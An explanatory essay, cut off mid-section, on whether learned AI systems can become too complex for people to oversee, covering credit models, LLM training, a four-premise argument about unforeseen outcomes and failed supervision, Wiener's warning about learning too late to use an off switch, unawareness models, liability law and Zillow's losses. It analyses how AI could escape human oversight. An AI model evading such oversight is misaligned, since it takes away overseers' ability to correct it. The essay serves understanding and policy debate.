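# Can machine learning systems become too complex for people to oversee? The argument about unforeseen outcomes and its science-fiction framing

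## How a system learned from past data differs from one written as rules

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their behaviour from data and feedback, rather than from instructions written by a person, as in older software. Banks use it to score loan applicants, and since late 2022 many people have used it through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because no person writes out the resulting behaviour, designers can expect surprises without knowing which ones. People have long warned, for this reason, that such systems may become too complex to oversee. Journalists and politicians often illustrate the warning with fiction, usually HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. Frankenstein's creature is a distant precursor of both.

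AI researchers have both written rules for programs and built programs that learn from data since nearly the start of the field. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had built a checkers program that estimated each side's chance of winning, coined the name "machine learning" in 1959. By 1980 most AI researchers preferred "expert systems", for which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. Statistical learning recovered in the 1990s. After a learned program won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, machine learning became so dominant that many people now use "AI" and "machine learning" as synonyms.

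### One loan decision, made three ways

Suppose a bank's credit manager writes a rule to refuse a loan to anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of yearly income, and a programmer turns it into a line of code. People decided everything, including that only debt and income matter. An inspector can read the rule in seconds and work out the answer for any applicant. Written rules still produce surprises. An applicant with large savings but no income has no debt-to-income ratio, because a computer cannot divide by zero, and the manager may never have thought of such a case. But anyone who investigates can trace the problem to that line and the person who wrote it.

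The bank could instead fit a rule to its own records. It has files on thousands of past borrowers, with three facts about each and a note of whether the borrower repaid. An analyst picks a formula with blanks in it, a kind that statisticians call a linear regression:

estimated chance of repayment = b₀ + b₁ × (debt ÷ income) + b₂ × (years in current job) + b₃ × (credit score)

The blanks b₀ to b₃ are the model's *parameters*, its adjustable numbers, and *training* is the search for good values for them. The computer starts with arbitrary values, estimates the chance of repayment for borrowers whose outcome the bank already knows, and compares each estimate with the outcome, counting 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. The analyst chooses an error measure, commonly the average of the squared gaps between estimate and outcome. This measure is the *objective*, the quantity that training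 minimizes (or maximizes, if the designers use a score instead of an error). The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the formula gave 0.81 to a borrower who repaid, the gap is 0.19, and each coefficient moves up by a small step proportional to 0.19 times that borrower's figure for the matching fact. After many passes through the files, the error stops falling. The analyst then freezes the parameters and checks the formula on past loans left out of training, and the bank applies it to new applicants. Algebra can give the best values directly for a formula this small, but large models have no such shortcut and need the repeated small steps.

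Suppose training produces a formula that starts at 0.70, subtracts 0.60 times the share of income an applicant owes, and adds 0.01 for each year in their job and 0.0004 for each point of their credit score (invented figures). The bank lends to anyone whose total is above 0.75. Ana owes 45% of her income, has held her job for ten years and has a credit score of 700. Her total is 0.81, so she gets the loan that the written rule would have denied her. Ben owes 35%, has held his job for one year and has a credit score of 500. His total is 0.70, so he is denied the loan that the rule would have given him. In this formula, one more year in a job makes up for extra debt worth about 1.7% of income, a trade-off that came from the records and that nobody at the bank chose.

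An inspector can still read the model and see its faults. For example, it gives an applicant with no debt, twenty years in the job and a score of 800 a result of 1.22, which can't be a probability because it is above 1. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a law-journal article by a legal scholar and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a regression of the same size, with age, gender and credit score as inputs. The article describes it as a learned model that people can easily understand and change where policy requires a different answer.

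A neural network has the same ingredients but far more blanks. It passes its inputs through layers of small calculations, each of which adds up weighted results from the layer before and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The weights are the parameters. Nubank, a digital bank, uses such a network for the decision in this example. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network takes in a customer's raw transactions: whether money came in or went out, roughly how much, on what date, and the description on the statement. The researchers first trained it to predict the next item in customers' transaction histories. They then trained it on 203 million rows, each recording whether one customer was 65 days late on a payment six months after a particular date. The larger of the two versions they compared has about 330 million parameters.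 Nubank uses the system in credit decisions for over 100 million people.

Credit modellers use a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Nubank's network improved AUC by 1.25% over the bank's previous model. That gain looks small to an outsider, but it is about three times what the bank expects from a successful upgrade.

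An inspector could read the system's code, its list of inputs, its definition of lateness, its test results, and every one of its parameters, but no single parameter is the weight on debt or on years in a job. Whatever the network has learned about, say, the timing of a salary is spread across a great many parameters. This is the underlying cause of *opacity*, people's inability to say why a system gave a particular output even when they have full access to it. Even the system's designers learn about it largely by experiment. To find out what each of three sources of transactions contributed, Braithwaite and colleagues trained small versions on different combinations and compared the scores. Adding the third source to the other two made the predictions worse. The researchers attributed this to crowding, since the network can take in only a limited number of transactions at once and the extra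 ones displaced others that carried more information.

Other financial firms have done the same. Revolut's largest model has a billion parameters, and Visa has trained one on six billion card transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow.

### What designers still choose

Hadfield and Clark write that the software in such systems is "written not by a human but by the machine itself", a claim popularly put as "nobody programmed it". Both descriptions are true of the parameters but of little else, because people design the learning procedure and set the objective, as Hadfield and Clark's own account makes clear. The credit models show how much people still decide.

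For *PRAGMA*, the paper on Revolut's model, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) had 24 billion banking events from 26 million customer records. They cut the record off at 25 months because older events could reflect products and habits that no longer exist. They were worried about *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system trained on and those it is used on. The data can also contain human mistakes. An automated check at Nubank found that when customers prepaid "buy now, pay later" purchases, the timestamps of the original transactions changed, which leaked information from the future into the training records.

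The objective depends on a judgement about what counts as a bad borrower, and the two banks judged differently. Revolut's model estimates the chance of default within the first 12 months. Nubank counts a customer as bad if they are 65 days late at the six-month mark, so a customer who is 60 days late counts as a success. More training would not correct that choice, because the model's errors are measured against it.

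A network's architecture, meaning its layout and the form of its inputs, sets a different kind of limit. Nubank's designers sorted amounts into 21 bands, so the network receives identical inputs for two payments in the same band unless their dates or descriptions differ. The designers also kept 291 facts that people had chosen or worked out by hand, such as average spending over a period and scores from credit bureaus. In a trial on a smaller set of data, these facts alone predicted default better than the raw transactions alone, and combining the two worked best. So a good part of what this network learned depends on information that analysts had already decided to look at.

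Designers also choose the tests. Nubank's team worried that the network would rely on merchant names or habits specific to one period, so they tested it on six more months of data from after the training period. The network kept its advantage over the old model.

Designers' control over the last choice, where the system is used, depends on the type of system. A bank that builds a credit model knows what the model is for, but the developers of a general-purpose language model "cannot possibly anticipate and test for" every use, as Hadfield and Clark point out. Some of the people who use the model had no part in building it and may know little about how it can go wrong.

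### Learning that goes beyond the historical record

Journalists often describe AI models as "trained on historical data". The phrase is accurate for a credit model. Nubank must wait six months to learn whether a customer fell behind on payments, so even its newest training example is half a year old. But for the chatbots and *agents* of 2026, it describes only the first stage of training. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions.

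*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes all the stages of training for one current model, whose larger version has 1.02 trillion parameters. The first stage, pre-training, used 30 trillion tokens, which in this case are words, fragments of words, and comparable pieces of images and sound. The text came from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. The objective in this kind of pre-training is to predict the next token, and the material is a record of the past. That description is no longer wholly true across the industry, since Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text, which is generated by computers, among the contents of the corpus.

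Next, developers usually have people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They then fit a second model to those choices so that it can score new answers as the raters probably would. Anthropic lists such preference data among its training material for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the document that describes the model and its safety tests) also lists material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

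Then comes *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The system makes attempts, a test or a grader scores them, and the adjustment of the parameters makes the better attempts more probable in future. At each step Xiaomi's engineers gave the model 1,568 tasks and had it try every task 16 times, about 25,000 attempts in all. In the basic form of the calculation, each attempt earns 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the training signal is the difference from the average of its group:

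A = R − R̄

where R is the score of the attempt and R̄ the average over the 16. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The parameters then shift to make the tokens in the successful attempts likelier and those in the failures less likely. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail there is no difference to learn from, and the engineers drop the group.

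Nobody wrote those attempts, and no archive contains them. AI agents also produced much of the setting. For tasks that imitate office work, they made up files, filled databases and built local imitations of commercial software. Models did part of the grading too. For many programming tasks, a grading model compared the attempts that passed and shifted credit towards the better ones. In the office tasks, a version of MiMo from an earlier stage of training marked whatever a simple check could not. Part of the objective is therefore stored in the parameters of another learned system, and an inspector cannot read it there as they would read a formula.

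This self-generated experience affects behaviour much more than its small volume suggests. One step of reinforcement learning uses roughly 3 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of what pre-training used. Yet on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the course of reinforcement learning, by Xiaomi's own measurement. Someone who wants to inspect the training material could, in principle, read through a historical record before training starts, but the model produces its attempts only during training, and they depend on how training has already changed it.

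Designers also influence how a learned system behaves. Xiaomi's team made 68% of the training tasks programming and 4% cybersecurity, and deducted marks for successful attempts that ran much longer than others. OpenAI attributes the better conduct of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how attempts were graded in reinforcement learning.

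### The argument in four premises

A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data or feedback, within limits that people set. Hadfield and Clark see a gap opening between what designers intend such a system to do and what it does, and they expect the gap to grow as the systems become more capable. They contrast this with a car engine, in which a spark ignites fuel, the fuel drives a piston and the piston turns the wheels, each part serving a purpose its designer had in mind. One reason they give for the gap is that learned systems are general and end up in settings their designers never considered. The other is that people build them to find patterns and solve problems that people cannot, which makes the results hard to check. They call this a difficult problem for government but do not call it impossible.

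The argument that learned systems may escape human oversight takes the same starting point and goes further. Its premises are these:

1. The behaviour of a learned system comes from training; no person wrote it.
2. That behaviour will sometimes depart from what the designers expected.
3. People cannot fully understand the system or predict what it will do.
4. People cannot supervise it well enough to catch every serious departure.

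Therefore some serious outcomes will be neither anticipated nor caught.

Premise 1 is the reason for premise 2. If premise 3 is true, people can't find every departure in advance, and if premise 4 is true, they can't stop every one as it happens. The conclusion depends on both premises 3 and 4, because an outcome that nobody predicted does little harm if somebody notices it in time.

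## What it means to foresee that something unforeseen will happen

Designers who accept premise 2 expect their system to surprise them but cannot say how. These are compatible because they can expect some surprise without expecting any particular one. Similarly, a proofreader who has corrected every error she could find in a long book still expects the printed copy to contain a few, though she cannot say on which pages. Philosophers call a stricter version of this the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book and also believes the preface, which admits that some sentence is probably wrong.

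A *foreseen unforeseen* is an outcome of a kind that people expect, but whose details nobody anticipates. The phrase is not an established technical term, although people have used similar ones. In the conference abstract *Foreseeing the Unforeseen*, Gould (2022) called for a structured risk assessment of AI that covers unintended as well as intended behaviour. She modelled it on the rules for drones and on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that deals with harm from a system in which nothing has broken.

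### Four states of knowledge

The best-known classification is from Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, who in 2002 distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Mind Matters' *What Computers Can't Know* (2024) applies his terms to AI and concedes that nobody can prepare for an unknown unknown "except to expect the unexpected". Expecting the unexpected should be a separate category, as the credit manager from the loan example can show.

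She knows from her records that 3% of approved borrowers default. This is a known risk with a known probability, and she can charge interest to cover it. She also wonders whether unemployment will jump next year. This is a known unknown, because she has thought of the event but has no reliable probability for it. She never thought of the applicant with large savings and no income, whose debt ratio the computer could not calculate. That applicant is an *unforeseen contingency*, a possible event that the planners did not consider. Now suppose she has launched enough rules to suspect that this one, too, will meet some case she has missed. She asks the programmer to have the code send any application it can't process to a clerk. The clerk then catches the applicant with no income, even though nobody had thought of such a person when the programmer wrote that line.

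So people can sometimes prepare for an event they cannot describe. In the magazine essay *Humans should fear AI not for the reasons we imagine*, Diaz argues instead that people can ward off any disaster they can imagine, and should fear only the one they cannot, because nobody can prevent it. Both claims are too strong. Epidemiologists had imagined a pandemic many times before 2020, but that did not prevent one. And a household fuse cuts the current in an overload even if the electrician never considered the cause, though it protects only against trouble that shows up as too much current.

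An outcome can also be unintended but still anticipated. The credit manager does not intend to turn away people who would have repaid, but she knows that any cut-off will turn some of them away. Technology and Society's *The Paradox of Technological Potential* draws this distinction in discussing the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who made unanticipated consequences a subject of study.

### An unexpected move and a plausible win

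In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its developers had trained it on human games and then on games against itself. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never play at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. The network trained to imitate human players put the probability that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

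Nobody forecast that move by AlphaGo, but a win was plausible. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous October, although Lee and many other professionals still expected him to win. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries about 13.3 bits of surprise, while the win carried 2 bits for an observer who gave AlphaGo a one in four chance of winning the game.

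A person can therefore predict results fairly well while predicting details poorly, and people often rely on this when they use learned systems. But Go makes results unusually easy to predict, because the rules fix the full list of possible results before play begins, and even a strange move can only help win or lose the game. No such list exists for an AI agent with access to a company's files, so the kind of result may be as unforeseen as the action that led to it.

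### Whether a machine can surprise its maker

People have argued about such surprises since before anyone had built a computer. In 1842 the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Ada Lovelace translated it the following year and added long notes, which appear with the article in Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook about her work, reprints the last note, Note G. In it she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She argued that the engine carries out only what people order, and that people can order only what they know how to do. If both premises are true, everything the engine produces was already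 within human knowledge.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered several versions of this objection, including the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out their behaviour too hastily or not at all. He thought the claim seems obvious only to people who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone who has learned long multiplication knows the complete rule for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, but still doesn't know the answer until they have done the work. Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Not knowing how a machine works therefore doesn't always mean being unable to predict what it will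 do, and premise 3 needs evidence for both.

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing answered too quickly. In *Taking Turing by surprise* (2018), she separates a weaker kind of surprise, an event that people failed to anticipate, from a stronger kind that makes them revise their understanding of the world or their place in it. A slip in Turing's arithmetic produces the weaker kind, while Lovelace's remark about originating something suggests the stronger. Move 37 is arguably of the stronger kind, since professionals studied it and changed their ideas about good play. But the weaker kind is enough to cause problems for oversight. A bank that overlooks a routine error in its data loses money even if the error doesn't change how it understands the world.

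By 1959 both sides had a real example to argue about, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play it had learned to beat the person who wrote it. He had given it the rules, an indication of what counted as progress, and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. The program then found weights for those factors, much as the bank's regression found weights for debt and years in a job.

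Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, drew a warning from programs of this kind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can give out only what someone has put in. He argued that machines already work much faster than people on some tasks, and that when such a machine also improves its own policy by learning, its designer loses an effective grasp of many of the steps by which it reaches its results. People may eventually understand those steps, but perhaps long after the machine has finished. Because people control things by feedback, they can prevent a disaster only if they have a way to change the machine's course and know when to use it. Even with a working off switch, they may learn too late that they should have pressed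 it.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles are sound but don't send signals about their position, so the patient falls. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The trouble comes less from the machine's speed than from how long the owner takes to find out. Neither example requires a machine more intelligent than a person. Wiener even allowed that people might, in principle, eventually be able to understand every machine. He also retold fables in which magic carries out wishes too literally, and a later section discusses their role in public debate.

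Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

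Samuel and Wiener agreed about the facts, since Wiener's own example was the checkers program that beat its programmer, but they disagreed about what followed from them. Samuel's argument is about where a program's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about whether people can foresee that behaviour and react in time. Both can be right, because a program may derive every move from its maker's rules while its maker has no idea what the next move will be, which is Turing's point about multiplication. Samuel's reply answers anyone who imagines a machine with a will that came from nowhere, but it does not address Wiener's argument about timing.

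Now that systems learn, the weakest of Lovelace's premises is that people can order a machine to do only what they themselves know how to do. Nubank's engineers ordered a rule for predicting defaults that none of them could have written down. Samuel's claim about rules is still partly true, because engineers set up the procedures. But when other models build the practice settings and grade some of the answers, as in Xiaomi's training, it is hard to argue that someone specified the resulting "intentions" in advance. His exception for malfunctions is also too narrow now, because a learned system usually goes wrong while its hardware and code run as they should. The vehicle standard in Gould's abstract addresses this situation.

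Samuel never changed his mind. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. He also noted, fairly, that Wiener had made the opposite mistake in 1952 by thinking computers would remain severely limited. Two decades without a catastrophe counted against immediate alarm, but most computers of that period ran rules that people had written, so their record provides little evidence about systems that learn.

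### How economists model an incomplete list

Economists came to the problem through contracts. A firm and its supplier can't write a clause for an event that neither has thought of, so they agree on who will decide when something comes up. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, surveyed attempts to model this mathematically. They use "unforeseen contingency" to mean something a person does not think of when deciding, even if she could have done so with more time, as distinct from an event she considered and gave a probability of zero. As a test, they suggest telling her that the event "might or might not happen". This gives her no information about whether it will, but it can change her decision if she had not thought of it. If someone remarks to the credit manager that an applicant might or might not have an income, she will rewrite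 her rule.

The difference also shows in what people know about their own ignorance. A basketball fan who has forgotten how Vancouver did against Sacramento knows that he doesn't know. If he has never imagined that the American league might set up a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues state three conditions that any account of such unawareness should meet:

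1. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
2. Someone unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that she does not know.
3. Nobody ever knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.

They add that a person can know she is unaware of some event, as long as she doesn't know which event it is. The proofreader is in this position, so the contradiction is only apparent.

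Together, the three conditions conflict with the standard mathematical models of decisions. Suppose the manager is unaware of an event E, and call this fact U. By condition 1, she is unaware of U. By condition 2, applied to U, she does not know that she does not know U. By condition 3, nobody can ever know U, so "she does not know U" is true in every possible situation, like "it will rain or it won't". She therefore does not know at least one statement that is true in every situation. In standard models, people know all such statements, so nobody can be unaware of anything. This is because the models give the analyst and the decision-maker the same list of possibilities.

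One way around this is to ask how someone with a short list would value an option whose results depend on something missing from it. In an example from the survey, a person can buy an umbrella, save the money, or invest it in Haiti, and thinks only about rain. The umbrella is worth 5 or 6 to him, and saving 0 or 8, depending on the weather. The investment pays 10 normally and loses 100 if there is a revolution. If he takes for granted that there will be no revolution, he values the investment at 10 and chooses it. Paolo Ghirardato proposed that he should instead keep the whole range of results in view and give the worst a weight α, a measure of his pessimism:

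value of investing = α × (−100) + (1 − α) × 10 = 10 − 110α

If the chance of rain is 50%, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average, so he should invest only if α is below about 4%. This approach is weak, as Dekel and colleagues observe, because it takes the person's view of the possible results as given. He must already have the loss of 100 in mind, which he would not if the loss were unforeseen.

David Kreps started from behaviour instead. People who suspect that they have missed something tend to avoid committing themselves, and will pay to keep options open. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, someone who values a menu of options in this way acts as if she had imagined a set of futures, expected to find out which was real, and planned to choose the best option then:

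value of a menu = the sum, over the imagined futures, of the value of the best option on the menu in each

Suppose a person has three options, each worth 1 in a different one of three imagined futures and nothing in the other two. Added up across the futures, a menu with one option is worth 1, a menu with two is worth 2, and a menu with all three is worth 3. If she were certain which future was coming, she could pick the right option today, and the extra choices would be worth nothing. Her preference for longer menus therefore suggests that she expects to learn something she can't yet specify.

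An observer can't infer the futures she has in mind from her liking for larger menus. Suppose each option is worth 2 in one future, 1 in another and 0 in a third, and no two options are worth the same in any future. Menus of one, two and three options are then worth 3, 5 and 6, so she ranks them exactly as before. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini found that the set of futures becomes unique if menus can contain lotteries. The observer still can't infer the probabilities, because the options may be worth different amounts in different futures, and doubling a future's probability while halving everything at stake in it leaves every choice the same.

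Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002), in *Unforeseen Contingencies*, use the same name for a different problem. In their model, people know the probabilities and consequences of the events, but any finite description of the events leaves out features that matter. After long testing, a developer might be in this position, knowing that a system misreads about one contract in fifty but unable to specify which ones, because the errors depend on wording in too many ways. She cannot exclude the bad cases by listing them, but she can calculate an average loss, unlike someone who has never thought of the failure.

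### What reversibility is worth

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A company can install a system in a way that lets it go back to the old one, or in a cheaper way that does not. The reversible installation costs 10 more. If a failure occurs that was on nobody's list, it costs 50 with the reversible installation and 500 with the irreversible one. Call the chance of such a failure p, and assume that it is the same for both and that at most one occurs. The expected costs, apart from the expenses that both share, are:

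reversible: 10 + 50p

irreversible: 500p

The reversible installation is cheaper on average when 10 + 50p is less than 500p, which means when p is greater than 10/450, or about 2.2%. If the chance of failure is 5%, the reversible installation costs 12.5 on average and the other costs 25. If the chance is 1%, the averages are 10.5 and 5, so the reversible installation isn't worth the extra money. The company doesn't need to know what the failure would be, only roughly what it would cost and whether its probability is above the threshold. A later section covers staged release and other practical ways of keeping a system reversible.

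The list of known failures does not supply p. Suppose the engineers have listed six failures whose probabilities add up to 5%. The other 95% covers everything else, and studying the six more carefully doesn't show how much of that 95% consists of unlisted failures. A planner can set aside some probability for "something else". Delacroix describes a similar device in machine learning, where some methods end up with so little uncertainty after many examples that new ones no longer change their estimates, and researchers keep a little uncertainty in reserve to prevent this. But the Planner's choice of reserve then determines whether reversibility is worthwhile, which it is at 3% but not at 2%.

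Experience with similar systems is of limited help in estimating p. If 100 comparable installations have run without any unlisted failure, a statistician using the conventional 95% confidence level can rule out only values of p above about 3%. It would take 134 clean installations to bring that limit below the threshold. Where incidents have occurred, an estimate that Turing devised with his colleague I. J. Good can help. It puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 12 out of 200 incidents were one of a kind, that share is 6%. If 30% of installations have an incident, p is then about 1.8%, slightly below the threshold. These calculations assume that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true of a system with new abilities. The estimate also does not show how much a new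 kind of failure would cost.

The company could ignore probabilities and compare worst cases, 60 against 500. This rule favours the reversible installation, but it would do so even if that installation cost 400 more, no matter how unlikely the failure. Dekel and colleagues mention a similarly cautious rule for menus, and doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a dislike of unforeseen events from an ordinary dislike of unknown probabilities. In practice, a company has to defend its estimate of p by arguing from how new the system is and how often comparable ones have surprised their makers.

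### What the law expects people to foresee

Courts distinguished the kind of harm from its details long before AI. In the common law of negligence, a careless person generally pays only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, and the vapour exploded, severely burning one of them. Britain's highest court found for the boy because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), furnace oil spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges refused damages for the fire because they accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water.

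Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. "Damage from spilled oil" would have covered the fire. Legal realists, who look for the practical reasons behind judgments, suspect that judges first decide who ought to pay and then find the harm foreseeable or unforeseeable to match. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane treats this flexibility as an advantage because it would let courts adapt the concept to AI.

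The paradox in Rane's title is that ordinary users cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while the companies best able to investigate it have little incentive to do so. She argues that users misjudge a fluent system because they judge it as they would a fluent person. Companies, however, can run tests, and they know from experience that their systems will do unexpected things. Rane therefore wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A company could rebut the presumption by publishing full analyses of its system's behaviour and letting independent testers try it on realistic uses. She also wants courts to ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the use at hand, and whether a person could override it.

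Her case is persuasive about who has the information, but less so about what users can foresee. She cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes. No customer could have predicted the cubes, but a shopkeeper who handed the ordering to an untested assistant could predict some foolish purchase, and under the approach in *Hughes* that might be enough for foreseeability. Juries also have not excused users as fully as she implies. She writes that Tesla's attempt to blame the driver did not convince the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 case about a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system. The jury held Tesla liable, but it assigned about two thirds of the fault to the driver.

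The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. He thought that neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict, even in principle, what it will do after it has gone on learning in use. He concluded that nobody can justly be blamed for a growing class of harms, and that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the practice of holding someone responsible is flexible enough for people to extend it to new technologies.

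Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a machine's particular acts can't be predicted to the conclusion that no one is responsible for them. A manufacturer who can't predict those acts may still foresee that some of them will do harm, and it chooses whether to sell the machine, to whom, and with what safeguards. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict its movements either, but courts have long made the keeper pay for the injuries it causes. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer should compensate the machine's victims. It is harder to say whether anyone deserves moral blame for an accident that happens despite reasonable precautions, and Matthias may have a point about those cases.

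Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, as the keeper of a tiger can. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after it is sold. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

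The protection covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Ben, whom the learned formula turned down in the loan example, would get nothing, because his loss was purely financial. Foreseeability also matters because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The directive lets member states withdraw this defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may differ between countries. Where the defence remains, a manufacturer might argue that no known test would have revealed a particular failure, and the injured person might reply that everyone in the industry knew such systems fail in ways that tests miss. Courts will have to decide whether that general knowledge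 defeats the defence.

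## Why a record of the past can mislead a learned system

Training fits a system to past cases, and people then use it on new ones. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave two conditions for this to work, and *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan, 2022) applies them to law. The past cases must contain a pattern that a machine can detect, and the new cases must come from the same source as the old. The usual test checks only the first condition. When the credit analyst tests the formula on old loans set aside from training, those loans come from the same files, years and kinds of customer as the training loans.

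A system can therefore pass its tests and still behave in ways its designers didn't expect (premise 2). This can happen because new cases differ from the old ones, because the old cases fit several rules that give different answers for new ones, or because the record measures something other than what the designers wanted to know.

### A changing market and the homes Zillow bought

Distribution shift can arise because the world changes or because someone moves the system to a new place. The bank's formula adds 0.01 for each year in a job because, in its records, people who had been in their jobs longer were more likely to repay. If the town's oldest employer is about to close, long service no longer predicts repayment as well as it did, and the unchanged formula will give some of its best scores to people who are about to lose their pay.

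Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It planned to repair and resell the homes, and to charge the people it bought them from a fee of 5% to 9%. According to Fortune (2022), its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors to expect up to $20 billion in yearly revenue from the programme within three to five years. The business had thin margins and depended on forecasts of what a home would sell for some months later.

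In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. Barton said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company wrote off about $304 million on homes it had bought that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in three months and sold 3,032.

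House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, so Zillow was forecasting in a market unlike most of those in its records. But Zillow could have lost money on its estimates even in a steady market. Suppose the estimates are $10,000 too high for half of all homes and $10,000 too low for the other half, so they are right on average. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, and Zillow overpays by $10,000 on every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* treats it as central to the failure. It is also a distribution shift, which Zillow caused by using the estimates to make offers. The estimates might be accurate for homes in general, but sellers chose which homes Zillow bought. Gregor Matvos, an economist interviewed on the radio station WCBE, said that a firm in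 a hurry can't value a house as precisely as a buyer who inspects it thoroughly and takes two months to complete the sale.

Investors who are suing Zillow put more of the blame on its managers. According to a federal judge's summary in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), they allege that Zillow first set its offers using an algorithm and advice from pricing analysts, then fell behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup", which put "overlays" on the prices to buy homes faster. The *Zillow amended complaint* alleges that executives had decided the model was pricing homes too low for the market and so missing its volume targets. No jury has tested these claims, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports a trial date of September 2027.

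Zillow did not say how much of the loss came from the model and how much from the managers, so any percentage would be a guess. If the investors are right, managers are responsible for whatever Zillow paid above the algorithm's price. Even if they are wrong, managers chose to buy about three homes for every one they sold, committing money before they could see how earlier purchases had turned out. Zillow expected nearly half of the combined loss it announced to come mainly from homes it had not yet bought. Barton traced the trouble to forecasting errors, but the pace of buying determined how much those errors cost.

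*Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports that researchers at Stanford's business school had spelled out the risks of this kind of home-buying months before Zillow gave it up, so they, at least, had foreseen the loss.

### Many models that fit the same past

A system can also go wrong because the past leaves its rule undecided. Suppose a bank wants to predict an applicant's income next year from the income they declare and the income on their tax return:

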